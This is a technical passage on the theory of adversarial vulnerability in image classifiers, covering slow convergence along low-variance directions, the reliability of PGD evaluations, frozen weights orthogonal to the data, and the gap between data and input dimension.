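Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. If the loss has curvature λ along some direction, a step size above 2/λ makes each update overshoot by more than the last, and the weights diverge. The direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the step size for every direction. In linear and logistic regression, the curvature along a direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the inputs along it.

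In the earlier example with two input directions, the standard deviations were 1 and 0.01. Curvature is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it was 10,000 times greater along the first direction. This is why the second weight learned so much more slowly than the first.

Logistic regression is slow for a similar reason. With a step size of 1, each step changes the second weight by no more than the average size of the inputs along its direction, which is at most 0.01. The weight has to reach about 100 for the feature to shift the output by 1 on a typical input, and that takes at least 10,000 steps.

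### The convergence theorems

Haldar and colleagues state two theorems for logistic regression. Let σ_high and σ_low be the standard deviations in the two groups of directions, and let D be the initial distance between the weights and their best values. To come within δ of the best values, gradient descent needs a number of steps of the order of

log(D/δ) for the high-variance weights, and

(σ_high/σ_low)² · log(D/δ) for the low-variance weights.

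The second number goes to infinity as σ_low goes to zero.

The other theorem is about the loss. Let C be the lowest loss that the high-variance weights can reach alone, which is of the order of ν log 2. Gradient descent reaches any loss above C in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the ratio of the standard deviations, but getting below C takes a number of steps proportional to the square of that ratio. If the classes don't overlap in the high-variance directions, C is zero and training is always fast. If they overlap slightly, the loss soon becomes small and then almost stops falling, which the preprint calls an "illusion of convergence".

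The theorems state these numbers as the fewest steps that gradient descent needs, but the proofs show instead that this many steps are enough. Simpler arguments, like the count of 10,000 steps above, do show that training is slow along low-variance directions. The proofs also confine the weights to a bounded region. Without that restriction there would be no best weights to converge to, because once a logistic model classifies every input correctly, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further.

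The theorems also cover a two-layer linear network, f(x) = wᵀAx. It computes the same functions as logistic regression with weights θ = Aᵀw, but it trains differently. Haldar and colleagues update w and A in turn. A step in w moves θ by the logistic regression step multiplied by AᵀA, a matrix that can stretch some directions and mix others. To prevent this, they first orthogonalize A, which makes AᵀA the identity matrix. A step in A moves θ by the logistic regression step multiplied by ‖w‖², which changes the step's length but not its direction. (The preprint has ‖w‖⁴, which doesn't affect the rate.) The same rates therefore hold for the network as for logistic regression.

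Ordinary training has no orthogonalization step, so the hidden layer can favour some directions. Experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez et al. and Movahedi et al. suggest that this matters a great deal in real architectures.

Second-order methods remove the ratio of variances from these rates. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which lengthens steps along flat directions and shortens them along curved ones. Networks have too many weights for this, so Haldar and colleagues use KFAC, which approximates the matrix one layer at a time.

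Faster learning along low-variance directions doesn't always help. In a linear model, dividing each step by the variance along its direction is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened inputs. Whitening made Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier extremely fragile because it magnified rounding errors, and a second-order method can't distinguish these errors from useful low-variance features like beaks.

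### High accuracy with a small margin

In a numerical version of the bird and insect example, wing length is measured from the midpoint between the two classes. It is spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.9 for birds and from −0.9 to 0.1 for insects. The beak feature is +0.1 for every bird and −0.1 for every insect. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, the boundary depends only on the ratio of the beak's weight to the wing's.

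| Beak weight ÷ wing weight | Accuracy | Smallest distance to the boundary | Average distance | Accuracy under perturbations of 0.05 | Accuracy under perturbations of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | (some inputs misclassified) | 0.40 | 85% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.35 | 93% | 72% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 100% | 38% |
| Beak only | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy reaches 100% when the two weights are equal, but the smallest birds and the largest insects then lie on the boundary. They move away from it as the beak's weight keeps growing, although test accuracy can't rise any further.

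Progress is also slower by then. Each training input changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. That probability is 0.7% when the output favours the right class by 5, and 0.005% when the margin is 10. Most of the remaining change comes from the inputs nearest the boundary, so the boundary keeps turning away from them, but more and more slowly.

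The table also shows a drawback of longer training that the slow-convergence account omits. As the beak's weight grows, the average distance to the boundary falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and the share of inputs fooled by perturbations of 0.2 rises from 30% to 100%. This is another case of boundary tilting. On separable data, gradient descent turns the boundary towards the one that maximizes the distance to the nearest training point, which in this example does not depend on wing length. Longer training therefore helps against perturbations smaller than the gap along the beak but eventually hurts against larger ones.

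A low-variance direction cannot separate two equally common classes by a wide gap. If the classes are centered at +m and −m along a direction, the variance along it is at least m², so a standard deviation of 0.01 limits m to at most 0.01. Even 1,000 such directions together would put the class centers at most about 0.32 from a boundary halfway between them.

### Longer training and second-order training

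If incomplete convergence causes vulnerability, ordinary training should make a network more robust if it continues long enough, and a second-order method should do so sooner. Haldar and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for 1,000 epochs, ten times in each setting. The baseline optimizer was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and the second-order version added KFAC to Adam. They did not train any of the networks on perturbed images.

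The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, and test accuracy stayed near 100% on MNIST and 95% on FashionMNIST for most of the run. But accuracy under attack kept rising for every attack size tested, and it rose faster with KFAC. On CIFAR-10, they trained a larger network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, for 4,000 epochs. They used only Adam because they had one GPU.

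| Data and training | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Figures the preprint quotes for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% after ordinary training |
| FashionMNIST, Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | about 40% | none |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% after ordinary training, 47.04% after adversarial training |

With batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance, longer training did not improve robustness on any of the three datasets. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the boundary that training eventually approaches. They argue that training without batch normalization maximizes the margin of the closest inputs, while training with it tends to give all inputs the same margin. If they are right, a network with batch normalization is vulnerable even after it has converged, so slow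 convergence can't be the whole cause of its sensitivity.

Proponents of this view also use it to explain why adversarial training works. Perturbing the training images adds variance in every direction. In the earlier example, adding perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1 along both directions would reduce the ratio of variances from 10,000 to 100, and gradient descent would learn the second direction about a hundred times faster. But the results of adversarial training depend on more than convergence too. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that error on perturbed CIFAR-10 test images falls briefly after the step size is cut, then rises as training continues.

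### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The network's 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack of 8/255 may overstate its robustness, because the attack was weak and accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A robust accuracy of 60% would be remarkable for a network that never trained on a perturbed image, and 13 percentage points higher than the figure for the adversarially trained network in the comparison.

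Haldar and colleagues used PGD with steps of 2/255 and one start per image. They set the number of steps to the size limit divided by the step size, which gives four steps for a limit of 8/255. A pixel can then reach the edge of its allowed range only if all four steps move it in the same direction, and the attack has no steps left to correct a bad start.

A more serious problem is that very long training can disable PGD without making a network any more robust. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the version of the logistic loss for several classes. For an image of class y, with logits z and probabilities p, that gradient is

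Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y.

As the correct class's logit grows relative to the others, p_y approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and the gradient shrinks. This doesn't affect PGD at first, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But in single-precision arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, and part of the gradient becomes zero. When the gap reaches around 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to step in.

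Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD failed because the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted class unchanged, made the attack work and gave a much more accurate measurement of robustness. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) identifies the endless growth of weights as one cause of such vanishing gradients. Training for thousands of epochs at nearly zero loss is likely to produce that growth.

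Vanishing gradients could account for all the main results of Haldar and colleagues. Longer training makes the logits larger, so the gradients vanish and PGD fails more often. KFAC lowers the loss faster, so the logits would grow sooner. Batch normalization limits this growth because it divides out the increase when the weights of a normalized layer double. Without it, doubling the weights in every layer multiplies the logits by about 16 in the MNIST network and 128 in the CIFAR-10 network.

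The size of the MNIST attack is another reason for doubt. A value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the 784 pixels have a total variance of at most 196. According to Melamed and colleagues' figures, the components after the first 153 hold 5% of that, or at most 9.8. In those directions, the average image of a class is therefore typically at most √9.8, or 3.1, units from the centre of the data. Changing each pixel by 0.3 can move an image up to 8.4 units. Even learning the low-variance features perfectly would hardly protect a digit against such a large change. Any real robustness at that size would have to come mainly from high-variance features, which gradient descent learns quickly according to the theory.

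The reported gains may still be real. The preprint reports only PGD attacks, and a simple test would be to repeat them with rescaled logits, more steps and several random starts. Another would be to run the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which uses differences between logits and gives the same result whatever their scale.

### Evidence from other networks

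Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, independently found the same delayed rise in accuracy under attack. They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10. It began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack nearly matched its ordinary test accuracy. They saw similar delays in other convolutional networks, in fully connected networks on MNIST and in a small language model. Adding batch normalization to the CIFAR-10 networks removed the effect or greatly delayed it.

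Their attack could move inputs further, with 10 steps of 0.0156, or 100 steps on MNIST, but it was still PGD and had the same weakness when logits are large. On MNIST, stronger weight decay delayed the rise in robustness. Weight decay also keeps logits small, so one would expect this delay if part of the rise came from vanishing gradients.

Humayun and colleagues offer a different explanation. They count how many boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions pass close to the data. Late in training, these boundaries move away from the training images and gather around the decision boundary, which leaves the network smoother near each image. Batch normalization keeps the region boundaries close to the data. The researchers don't know why the boundaries move so late. This might be because training converges slowly along low-variance directions, but their experiments don't separate directions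 by variance.

The best evidence that the delayed rise is real comes from *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They measured it with AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled to avoid failures like those of PGD. Accuracy under attack still rose long after test accuracy had settled. On MNIST, though, they allowed changes of only 0.03 per pixel, a tenth of the 0.3 in the preprint's most striking result. Longer training therefore seems to give real protection against small perturbations, as the example of the birds and insects also predicts, but the claims about larger perturbations remain unconfirmed.

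Fahradyan and colleagues trace the effect to a few values inside the network that grow far larger than the rest and push the data away from region boundaries. When they set the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random values left it at 38.75%. Zeroing the four largest also cut accuracy without an attack from 71.88% to 59.38%, so some of the drop under attack may reflect general damage to the network.

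Theoretical results differ on whether enough ordinary training makes a network robust, because they assume different data. Min and Vidal, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that it does for clusters centred on perpendicular points, with equal noise in every direction. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that it does not for another kind of data, where each hidden unit learns a large part of a useful feature plus a small mixture of many others, and an attacker can exploit the mixture. The network stays vulnerable even with unlimited training examples and a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial, so neither overfitting nor stopping too soon explains the vulnerability in that setting.

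## The view that weights orthogonal to the data are never trained

Fitted noise, class information and slow convergence can explain a network's response only to directions in which the training data vary at least a little. A linear model that starts from zero does not respond to directions that the data never enter, but a network can, because it starts from random weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi prove that training leaves the components of those weights perpendicular to the data unchanged, and that an attacker can exploit them. This vulnerability can arise without noisy labels or hidden features, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

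### Why the starting weights survive

Melamed and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single output,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), summed over i = 1, …, m,

where x has d coordinates and σ is the ReLU function. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class, +1 or −1. The coordinates of each weight vector wᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed. Gradient descent trains only the wᵢ, using the logistic loss L. The training inputs all lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ perpendicular dimensions empty.

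For a training input x with label y, the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

L′(y N(x)) · y · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x.

Everything before the final x is a single number, so the derivative is a multiple of the input. Each training step therefore changes wᵢ by a linear combination of training inputs. This combination lies in P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, written ŵᵢ, never changes.

The same reasoning works for deeper networks and other losses, as long as the first layer multiplies the whole input by a matrix of weights. Fixing the output layer is needed only to calculate how strongly the frozen weights affect the output. The training method matters more, because Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, which generally moves the step out of P unless P lines up with the pixel axes.

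For the weights to stay untrained, the data also have to be zero in the empty directions, not merely constant. The 65 pixels that are blank in every MNIST image have the value 0, so their weights stay frozen. But a common preprocessing step subtracts the same number from every pixel, which gives the blank pixels the same non-zero value. Each neuron's weights on those 65 pixels then change by equal amounts at every training step. This trains one direction, a uniform change to all 65 pixels, and leaves the other 64 directions frozen.

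### The size of the leftover gradient

At an input x₀ in P where k neurons are active, the component of the input gradient perpendicular to P is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over those k neurons. The frozen weights ŵᵢ do not affect the output for any input in P, so they influence neither training nor which neurons are active at x₀. After training they are still independent Gaussian vectors. The perpendicular component has ℓ coordinates, each with variance k/(md), so its squared length averages kℓ/(md).

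Theorem 4.1 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

A later theorem gives an upper bound twice the lower bound. If d = 784, the data span 32 dimensions and half the neurons are active, then ℓ = 752 and the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98. The typical value is 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

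Whether 0.69 is large depends on the size of the output. If N(x₀) = 5 (99.3% confidence), the boundary is about 5/0.69 = 7.2 units away, assuming it is flat. An input whose coordinates are around 1 has a length of about 28, so a perturbation that reaches the boundary is about a quarter as long as the input.

Melamed and colleagues expect the ratio to shrink in higher dimensions. Logistic training almost stops once every training input has an output of about log²d, so the inputs with the smallest outputs should be within roughly that distance of the boundary. The length of a typical input grows faster, as √d. But at MNIST's d = 784, log²d is about 44 and √d is only 28. √d doesn't overtake log²d until about 5,500 dimensions, so this argument is of little use for images as small as MNIST's.

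Researchers had already proved that small perturbations can fool ReLU networks with random weights. Melamed and colleagues point out that those proofs don't cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. Their result fills part of this gap, because training doesn't change the part of the weights perpendicular to the data, so that part stays random.

### One perturbation for every input

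A steep gradient at x₀ doesn't guarantee that there is a boundary nearby, so Theorem 5.1 constructs a perturbation that crosses one. It adds up the frozen weights of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of all neurons with positive output weights:

v = Σ ŵᵢ (over uᵢ < 0) − Σ ŵᵢ (over uᵢ > 0).

Moving an input along v changes what each neuron receives. For a neuron with a negative output weight, the change is proportional to

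ŵᵢ·v = ‖ŵᵢ‖² + (the overlap of ŵᵢ with the other neurons' terms).

The squared length is about ℓ/d. The overlap has a random sign and a typical size of √(ℓm)/d, so the squared length dominates when ℓ is much larger than m. Every neuron with a negative output weight then receives more input, and by the same calculation every neuron with a positive output weight receives less. Both effects lower the network's output, and moving along −v raises it.

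The definition of v doesn't involve x₀. One direction therefore works for every input in P, with its sign reversed for the other class, and only the length of the perturbation depends on the input. Melamed and colleagues call this a universal adversarial perturbation. They prove that a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

is enough, where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x₀).

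The proof uses v instead of the gradient at x₀ because the gradient adds up only the neurons active there. Following the gradient could switch on inactive neurons that push the output the wrong way, and the proof has no bound on their effect. The vector v includes every neuron, so following it moves each one in a helpful direction, even if it is inactive at x₀. The output initially falls more slowly along v than along the gradient, by about 0.49 per unit compared with 0.69 in the example with 784 dimensions.

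The theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, the theorem requires 567 empty dimensions for three hidden neurons and 906 for four, so it covers networks with at most three. Even if nearly all the dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph were empty, the limit would be about 200 neurons.

Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, which is plausible. The proof requires every neuron to move in the helpful direction. In a wider network, the overlaps become large enough to push many neurons the wrong way, but the overlaps have random signs, so they mostly cancel when the neurons' effects are summed. The initial slope of 0.49 doesn't require ℓ to be larger than m.

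The theorem's bound on the perturbation's length is also very loose. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the bound is 46 times the output, or 231 units for an output of 5, whereas the initial slope suggests about 10 units. At d = 784, the theorem allows a failure probability of up to 18%. It proves that small perturbations exist for narrow networks in very high dimensions. For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from the gradient theorem and experiments.

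On this view, a universal perturbation for one network would have little effect on another, because networks with separate random initializations have unrelated frozen weights even if they train on identical data. With 752 empty dimensions, if a step along one network's perpendicular gradient shifts its output by 1, it would typically shift the other's by about 0.04. Frozen weights therefore can't explain why adversarial perturbations so often transfer between networks.

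### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the sensitivity comes from the starting weights, shrinking them should reduce it. Theorem 6.1 lets each starting weight have a standard deviation of β, where the standard choice is 1/√d. With the same high probability as before, the gradient perpendicular to P is at most

β√(2kℓ/m).

Dividing the starting weights by ten therefore divides the bound by ten. Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2), which reduces the gradient to at most 1/√d.

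Weight decay shrinks the frozen weights during training instead. The data exert no pull on these weights, so each step simply multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. Theorem 6.2 states the result after T steps:

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ √(2kℓ/(md)).

The table shows the results of applying both theorems to the example with d = 784, ℓ = 752 and half the neurons active. The weight-decay rows use η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, and the distances are calculated as if the boundary were flat.

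| Starting weights and training | Typical perpendicular gradient | Distance to the boundary for an output of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard start | 0.69 | 7 |
| Standard start divided by 3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| β = 1/(d√2), about 40 times smaller | 0.017 | 290 |
| Standard start, 14,000 steps of weight decay | 0.34 | 15 |
| Standard start, 74,000 steps of weight decay | 0.017 | 290 |

In this network, the frozen weights limit the perpendicular slope everywhere, not just at x₀. Whichever neurons are active, the slope is at most the largest factor by which the matrix of frozen weights can stretch a vector. For a random matrix, this factor is about β(√m + √ℓ), which is 0.053 with 1,000 neurons and β = 1/(d√2). An input with an output of 5 is therefore at least about 94 units from any boundary in the perpendicular directions. The bound does not cover perturbations within P.

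Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, also connect robustness with the scale of the starting weights. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, and extend their analysis to other deep networks. In their experiments, the choice of starting weights made a difference of up to 50% under attack. Their theory bounds how far an attack can shift the output, with a factor for each layer of

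2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖,

where W₀ is the layer's starting weights, W\* is the weights that training converges to and t is the number of epochs.

They take this as evidence that longer training makes networks more vulnerable, but an upper bound can grow while the vulnerability stays the same. The 2ᵗ in the bound exceeds a million after 20 epochs, even though a run that converges brings the weights closer to W\*. Small steps give a bound that grows more slowly, but neither version distinguishes directions that the data occupy from directions that they don't. The experiments support smaller starting weights more strongly than the bound supports shorter training.

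### Experiments on flat data

Melamed and colleagues first tested the idea on seven points placed along a diagonal line in the plane. They used a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons. Unlike in the theorems, the network had biases and they trained both layers. With the usual starting weights, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. It was much further away when they divided the starting weights by three or added weight decay. A five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer gave similar results.

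They also trained two-layer networks on 25 points arranged in a flat grid in three dimensions, and again both changes moved the boundary away. One version does not quite match the theory, because every input had a third coordinate of 0.5 instead of 0, so training could change the weights on that coordinate.

These toy experiments have only one empty dimension, whereas Theorem 5.1 requires at least 257, even for a network of two neurons in 784 dimensions. The boundaries still passed close to the points, which supports the view that the condition is needed for the proof but not for the effect to occur in networks. However, the experiments only provide drawings of a few boundaries and do not measure distances over many random initializations.

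A larger experiment used three-layer networks and two datasets in 784 dimensions. One dataset contained random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, and the other was MNIST projected onto its first 32 principal components. Melamed and colleagues divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the networks and attacked 200 random points with PGD. They ran three versions of the attack, one unrestricted, one restricted to the data's subspace and one restricted to directions perpendicular to it.

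Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, as the theory predicts if the change removes only leftover weights. The lack of effect within the subspace also counts against the possibility that small starting weights made PGD fail in general.

The projection makes MNIST fit the theory by construction. It discards more than a tenth of the variance and leaves no variation in 752 directions, most of which have some in ordinary MNIST.

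### Directions that are almost empty

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) had already given the linear version of the frozen-weight argument and called the weights involved "untrainable". The paper addresses both attacks and ordinary inputs that come from a slightly different subspace than the training data. Such inputs can change the network's output by up to the perpendicular slope times their distance from the training data's subspace.

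They also considered inputs with a little random noise perpendicular to the subspace, with standard deviation σ. The perpendicular weights can then learn, but the time this takes is again proportional to 1/σ². In the earlier two-direction example, a weight along the low-variance direction would still keep about 90% of its random starting value after 1,000 steps. A low-variance direction can therefore behave almost like one with no variance when a network trains for a limited time.

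In the birds and insects example, slow training left a useful feature unlearned. Here it fails to remove random weights that were never useful, and the damage occurs even if the direction carries no information about the class.

Nor does finishing the training guarantee a small slope. With N training examples, He and colleagues find that the best-fitting perpendicular weight in linear regression is of the order of

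1/(σ√N),

even though the labels depend only on an input's position within the subspace. The linear model can't fit a curved relationship exactly, and what it misses acts like label noise. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed far more data than linear ones to keep the slope small.

### Whether longer training makes the leftover weights harmless

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that frozen weights are not the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability. Their argument, like the slow-convergence explanation that Haldar and Xing later proposed, concerns what happens when training continues for long enough. They use a theorem by Lyu and Li about networks trained with the logistic loss. Under certain conditions, the weights grow without limit while their direction (the weights divided by their norm) converges.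 In the limiting direction, each first-layer weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs, so it has no component perpendicular to the data.

This is consistent with the frozen-weight argument. The perpendicular weights stay the same size but become a smaller share of the total as the trained weights grow. The output grows with the trained weights, which moves the boundary farther away in the perpendicular directions.

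The process is very slow, however, because the output grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching an output of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5, and in the 784-dimensional example this only moves the boundary from 7 to 14 units away.

Training the later layers slows it further, since they amplify the frozen weights along with the trained ones. The effect is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which computes w·x with w equal to the product of its L layers. He and colleagues give the equation that w follows under gradient descent with very small steps, if the layers start out suitably balanced:

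dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/L) [∇J + (L − 1)(the part of ∇J along w)],

where J is the loss as a function of w. The gradient ∇J has no component perpendicular to the data, but w does, so the second term can change it. It follows from the equation that the perpendicular part of w grows in proportion to ‖w‖^(1−1/L). With one layer it is constant. With two it grows as the square root of ‖w‖, so quadrupling w doubles the perpendicular sensitivity and only doubles the distance to the boundary.

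Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights matter in practice because training always stops after a finite number of steps. They propose another cause that persists no matter how long training continues.

### The gap between data dimension and input dimension

In the model of Haldar and colleagues, each class consists of several clusters. A cluster's useful signal has s dimensions, and a rigid transformation places it in a space with ℓ extra dimensions, for a total of d = s + ℓ. Each cluster then receives its own random offset, with standard deviation τ in each of the d coordinates. Each input also has a small amount of added noise.

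Their main theorem is for two-layer ReLU networks after training has converged. With high probability, the network classifies a typical new input correctly, but a perturbation perpendicular to the signal can change its class. If there are K clusters and the smaller class contains a share c of them, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most of the order of

s / (cτ√(Kℓ)),

and its largest change to any single coordinate is at most of the order of

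s√(log ℓ) / (cτℓ).

The assumptions limit τ² to the order of s/d, so the total length of an offset stays bounded as the input dimension grows. If τ² is as large as this allows, the first bound levels off at about √s/(c√K) when ℓ is much larger than s. The second falls towards zero as √(s log ℓ/ℓ)/c, because a perturbation of roughly constant length is spread over more and more coordinates. With 100 times as many dimensions, each coordinate needs to change only about a tenth as much, apart from the slowly growing logarithm. Adding dimensions therefore helps an attacker who is limited in how much each pixel can change, but eventually stops helping one who is limited in the total length of the perturbation.

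The perturbation adds up the offsets of one class's clusters and subtracts those of the other class. It works because the network has learned these offsets. Haldar and colleagues describe the weights that respond to them as extra biases that carry none of the signal. But each cluster belongs to one class, so its offset helps identify the class. The theorem is therefore closer to the view of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, in which boundaries follow discriminative directions, than to the frozen-weight account. If there were no offsets or noise outside the signal's subspace, the argument would not yield a perpendicular perturbation.

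Their simulations support this reading. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 points whose signal had 100 dimensions. As the input dimension rose, the length of the perpendicular perturbation needed to cut accuracy to 10% fell and then levelled off. The share of each unrestricted perturbation that lay within the signal's subspace also fell.

Shrinking the starting weights by a factor of 100 made the networks only slightly more robust, and so did adding weight decay. With a step size of 0.1, a decay of 0.1 and 500 steps, the decay would have shrunk any frozen weights to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of their starting size. Most of the perpendicular vulnerability in these simulations must therefore have come from trained weights. This is also a limit of the remedies of Melamed and colleagues, which remove leftover weights but not sensitivity that the data keep reinforcing.

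#### Borders and higher resolution

Haldar and colleagues tested real images by adding grey borders to MNIST, which increased the input dimension. A border three pixels wide turns a 28 by 28 image into a 34 by 34 one, with 1,156 dimensions instead of 784, and leaves the distances between images unchanged. As the border grew, smaller perturbations fooled their convolutional network, and the Euclidean length of the perturbation required levelled off as predicted. They found the same trend on FashionMNIST for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

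These results don't show which mechanism was responsible. The border is the same in every image, so it contains no cluster offsets of the kind the theorem describes. Its grey value is nonzero, so training can adjust the response to it. A wider border also enlarges the network's first fully connected layer, which adds more random starting weights. Any of these changes could affect robustness.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The input dimension increased 25-fold across these resolutions, but the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, rising from about 21 to 23 by one method. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were easier to fool with a given change per pixel.

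The theorem explains this result poorly because enlarging photographs increases the distances between them. The highest resolution has about 25 times as many pixels as the lowest, which makes the distance between two photographs about five times as large. Over the same range, the theorem's bound on the change per coordinate falls by a factor of about four. The two effects roughly cancel, so the theorem would predict little change in vulnerability per pixel, which is what Tanay and Griffin found when they enlarged MNIST digits for a linear classifier. The ResNets' higher vulnerability could come from their architecture or from detail that only the larger photographs contain.

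### Curved data

Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to data on a curved surface. They ask when a small perturbation perpendicular to the surface at a point x₀ would change the predicted class. A flat subspace is the special case where the perpendicular directions are the same at every point.

When the data lie on a curved surface, the directions orthogonal to it differ from point to point, and the proof that weights along them stay frozen no longer holds. Training changes the weights along every direction in the span of the inputs, the smallest flat subspace through the origin that contains them all. Even data with very few intrinsic dimensions can span the whole input space. For example, two numbers specify the position of a single white pixel on a black background, but the 784 possible images of this kind at MNIST's size span all 784 input dimensions, so no direction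 is frozen.

A direction perpendicular to the surface at one image can lie along the surface at another. Training on the second image changes the network's weights in that direction, so the gradient can't be calculated from their random starting distribution. The gradient might be smaller or larger than in the flat case.

The theorem predicts only a modest effect from dimensions that are exactly zero throughout a real dataset. If the 65 blank pixels of MNIST were the only empty dimensions, the typical frozen gradient in the two-layer network would be 0.20 instead of 0.69. Reaching the boundary from an output of 5 would take a perturbation of about 25 units, but changing all 65 pixels from black to white gives only about 8. The best pattern of black and white in those pixels would typically shift the output by about 0.7. Most of an attacker's opportunities in such a network must therefore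 lie in directions where the images vary at least slightly.

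## Do networks ignore directions the training data never enter?

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, its margins at those frequencies became very large. Melamed and colleagues prove that training doesn't change a network's first-layer weights in directions the data never enter, so the network should keep the sensitivity it had from its random starting weights. The filtered images never enter 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions. Subtracting an average colour from every pixel doesn't change that, because a uniform shift affects only the lowest frequency.

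The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they describe different networks. The theorem requires a fully connected first layer and no weight decay, while the experiment used convolutional layers and weight decay. It is still unclear which of these differences made the DenseNet insensitive, and whether it was as insensitive as its margins suggest.

### Noise gives training a reason to suppress a direction

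Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also offer as evidence of invariance an artificial test in which only one of 100 input directions distinguished the classes. None of the other 99 directions was empty, because each contained noise with a variance of 1. If a network responds to this noise, its output varies in ways unrelated to the class, which raises its training loss.

In linear regression with plenty of data, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies a useless weight by 1 − ησ², where σ² is the variance along its direction. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the weight falls to 1% of its starting value in 44 steps. With σ = 0.01 this takes about 460,000 steps, and with σ = 0 the weight never changes.

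The calculation is exact for linear regression, and the theorem extends the zero-variance case to networks with a fully connected first layer. It is reasonable to infer that noise also suppressed the random starting weights of the ten-layer network in the artificial test, since that network had no weight decay or other explicit regularization to suppress them.

The artificial test is therefore compatible with frozen weights. But noise can't explain the low-pass experiment, where the network became insensitive to the high frequencies even though they had no variance.

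### Small filters train on every pattern

Each training step changes the weights of a fully connected first layer by a combination of whole training images, so the weights don't change in directions that are missing from every image. A convolutional filter has far fewer weights, often 3 by 3 for each colour, and each step changes them by a combination of small image patches. Its weights can therefore stay unchanged only in directions that are missing from every patch of every image.

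Low-pass images have no such missing directions. In a row of three pixels, a uniform area gives the pattern (1, 1, 1), and the slope of a wave gives a multiple of (1, 0, −1). The finest wave that the low-pass images keep repeats a little more slowly than once every four pixels, so its crest gives roughly (0.1, 1, 0.1). Every other pattern of three pixels is a combination of these. For example, the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1), which looks like a piece of the highest-frequency wave, equals 1.22 times the uniform pattern minus 2.22 times the crest.

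The same is true of a 3 by 3 patch. Combining each of the three row patterns with each of the three column patterns gives nine independent patches. For example, the patch where two crests cross has a value of about 1 at the centre, 0.1 on the four sides and 0.01 at the corners. These nine patches are enough to train all nine weights of a filter, so the proof that weights stay frozen doesn't apply.

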